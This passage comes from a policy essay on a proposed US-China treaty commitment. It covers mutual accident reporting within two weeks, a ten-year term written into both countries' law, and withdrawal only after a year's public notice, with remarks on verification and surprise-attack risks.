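A joint promise is stronger if the company and the government must each report an accident within two weeks of learning of it, whether or not the other does. This makes the government less likely to stay silent because its supplier has. It also gives a rival a simple test, since a company or government that misses the deadline has broken the promise, whatever the cause. Spies would not report themselves, so the rival would still have to investigate any intrusion it discovered first.

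> 8. The promise lasts for ten years. Both governments will write it into law, and either may leave only after giving a year's public notice.

If both countries wrote the promise into law, an official would no longer have to wonder whether it ends with Trump's or Xi's time in office. The law would bind an American president more tightly than a Chinese leader, whose party controls the legislature. A government preparing a surprise attack would not give notice that it was withdrawing, but it would have to break its own law and either persuade its suppliers to cooperate or replace them, all without anyone warning the other side.
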